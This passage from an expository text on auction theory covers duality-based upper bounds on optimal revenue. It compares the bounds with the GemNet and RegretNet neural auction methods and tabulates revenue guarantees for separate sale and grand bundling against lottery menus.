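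Lifting therefore both extends the bound and tightens it. For one good uniform on [0, 1] and a grid with only the values 1/2 and 1, the bound is 0.5 before lifting and 0.375 after it, while the true optimum is 0.25. For one buyer and two uniform goods, a grid of 200 values per good gives a bound of 0.552, close to the exact optimum of 0.549.

For auctions with several buyers, Jiang and colleagues compare their bounds with results from two earlier neural-network methods that search for auctions directly. GemNet produces auctions that are exactly DSIC, so its revenue is a lower bound on the optimum. RegretNet only penalizes gains from lying, so small gains remain. In the table, all buyers' values are uniform on [0, 1].

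| Setting | GemNet | RegretNet | Upper bound | Gap between GemNet and the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 buyers, 2 goods | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.892 | 1.8% |
| 3 buyers, 2 goods | 1.079 | 1.111 | 1.120 | 3.7% |

For two buyers, RegretNet's reported revenue is higher than any DSIC auction can earn. The buyers' remaining incentive to misreport is only about 0.001, but it inflates revenue by at least 0.016. For three buyers, RegretNet's reported revenue is below the upper bound on DSIC revenue, so the comparison does not show whether a DSIC auction could earn that much.

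Okada and Mikami's solution does not settle the exact optimum for two buyers here, but that optimum is probably closer to GemNet's figure than to the bound. In simulations by Kolesnikov, Sandomirskiy and colleagues, the best BIC auction earns about 0.881, and DSIC auctions cannot do better than BIC ones. But the simulations use a discretized problem and do not prove a bound for continuous values.

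For other distributions, the bound needs a correction proportional to the width of the grid cells. Jiang and colleagues find this correction too loose on coarse grids, so for values with density 2(1 − x) they report only the bound for the grid itself. With two buyers and two goods, this grid bound is 0.588, compared with 0.558 for GemNet, but it is not a certified bound for continuous values.

The network avoids storing a separate multiplier for every constraint, but computing the final bound still requires going through the whole grid. With three buyers, two goods and 35 values per good, the grid has about 1.8 billion profiles. Training on it took five to ten hours on up to four data-centre GPUs.

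### The cost of giving up lotteries

A seller can also settle for a simple menu. For one additive buyer with independent values, Giannakopoulos and Hahn derive the factor of 2.5 mentioned at the start, and several other guarantees, by treating the worst possible distribution as part of the optimization problem. This makes the problem nonlinear, so linear programming duality no longer applies. Weak duality still does, and a single well-chosen set of multipliers bounds the optimal revenue for every distribution at once. The bound involves the best revenue from each good alone and the average of each value after capping it at a level of one's choice. Different caps then give the following guarantees, as shares of the optimal revenue:

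| Menu | Independent values | Independent values, same distribution |
|---|---|---|
| better of separate sale and grand bundle | 40% | 46.5% |
| separate sale, ten goods | 34% | 34% |
| grand bundle, ten goods | 9% | 40% |

The guarantee for separate sale is 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), which tends to zero as the number of goods m grows. The guarantee for the grand bundle also tends to zero if the distributions differ, but stays at 40 percent if they are identical.

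The 40 percent guarantee is more than double the best one known before 2026, which was about 19 percent. Several groups improved on that result almost simultaneously. Cogentic, an AI agent framework used by Google researchers, autonomously derived a guarantee of about 28 percent. A proof by Huang reaches about 38 percent with probabilistic arguments instead of duality.

Neither separate sale nor grand bundling uses lotteries, so if values are independent, a seller who gives up lotteries can always keep at least 40 percent of the optimal revenue. The actual loss may be much smaller than the remaining 60 percent. Giannakopoulos and Hahn also construct an example in which the better of the two simple menus earns less than 46 percent of the optimum. But the menu that beats them also contains no lotteries, so the example shows the loss from restricting the seller to these two menus, not the loss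 from giving up lotteries.
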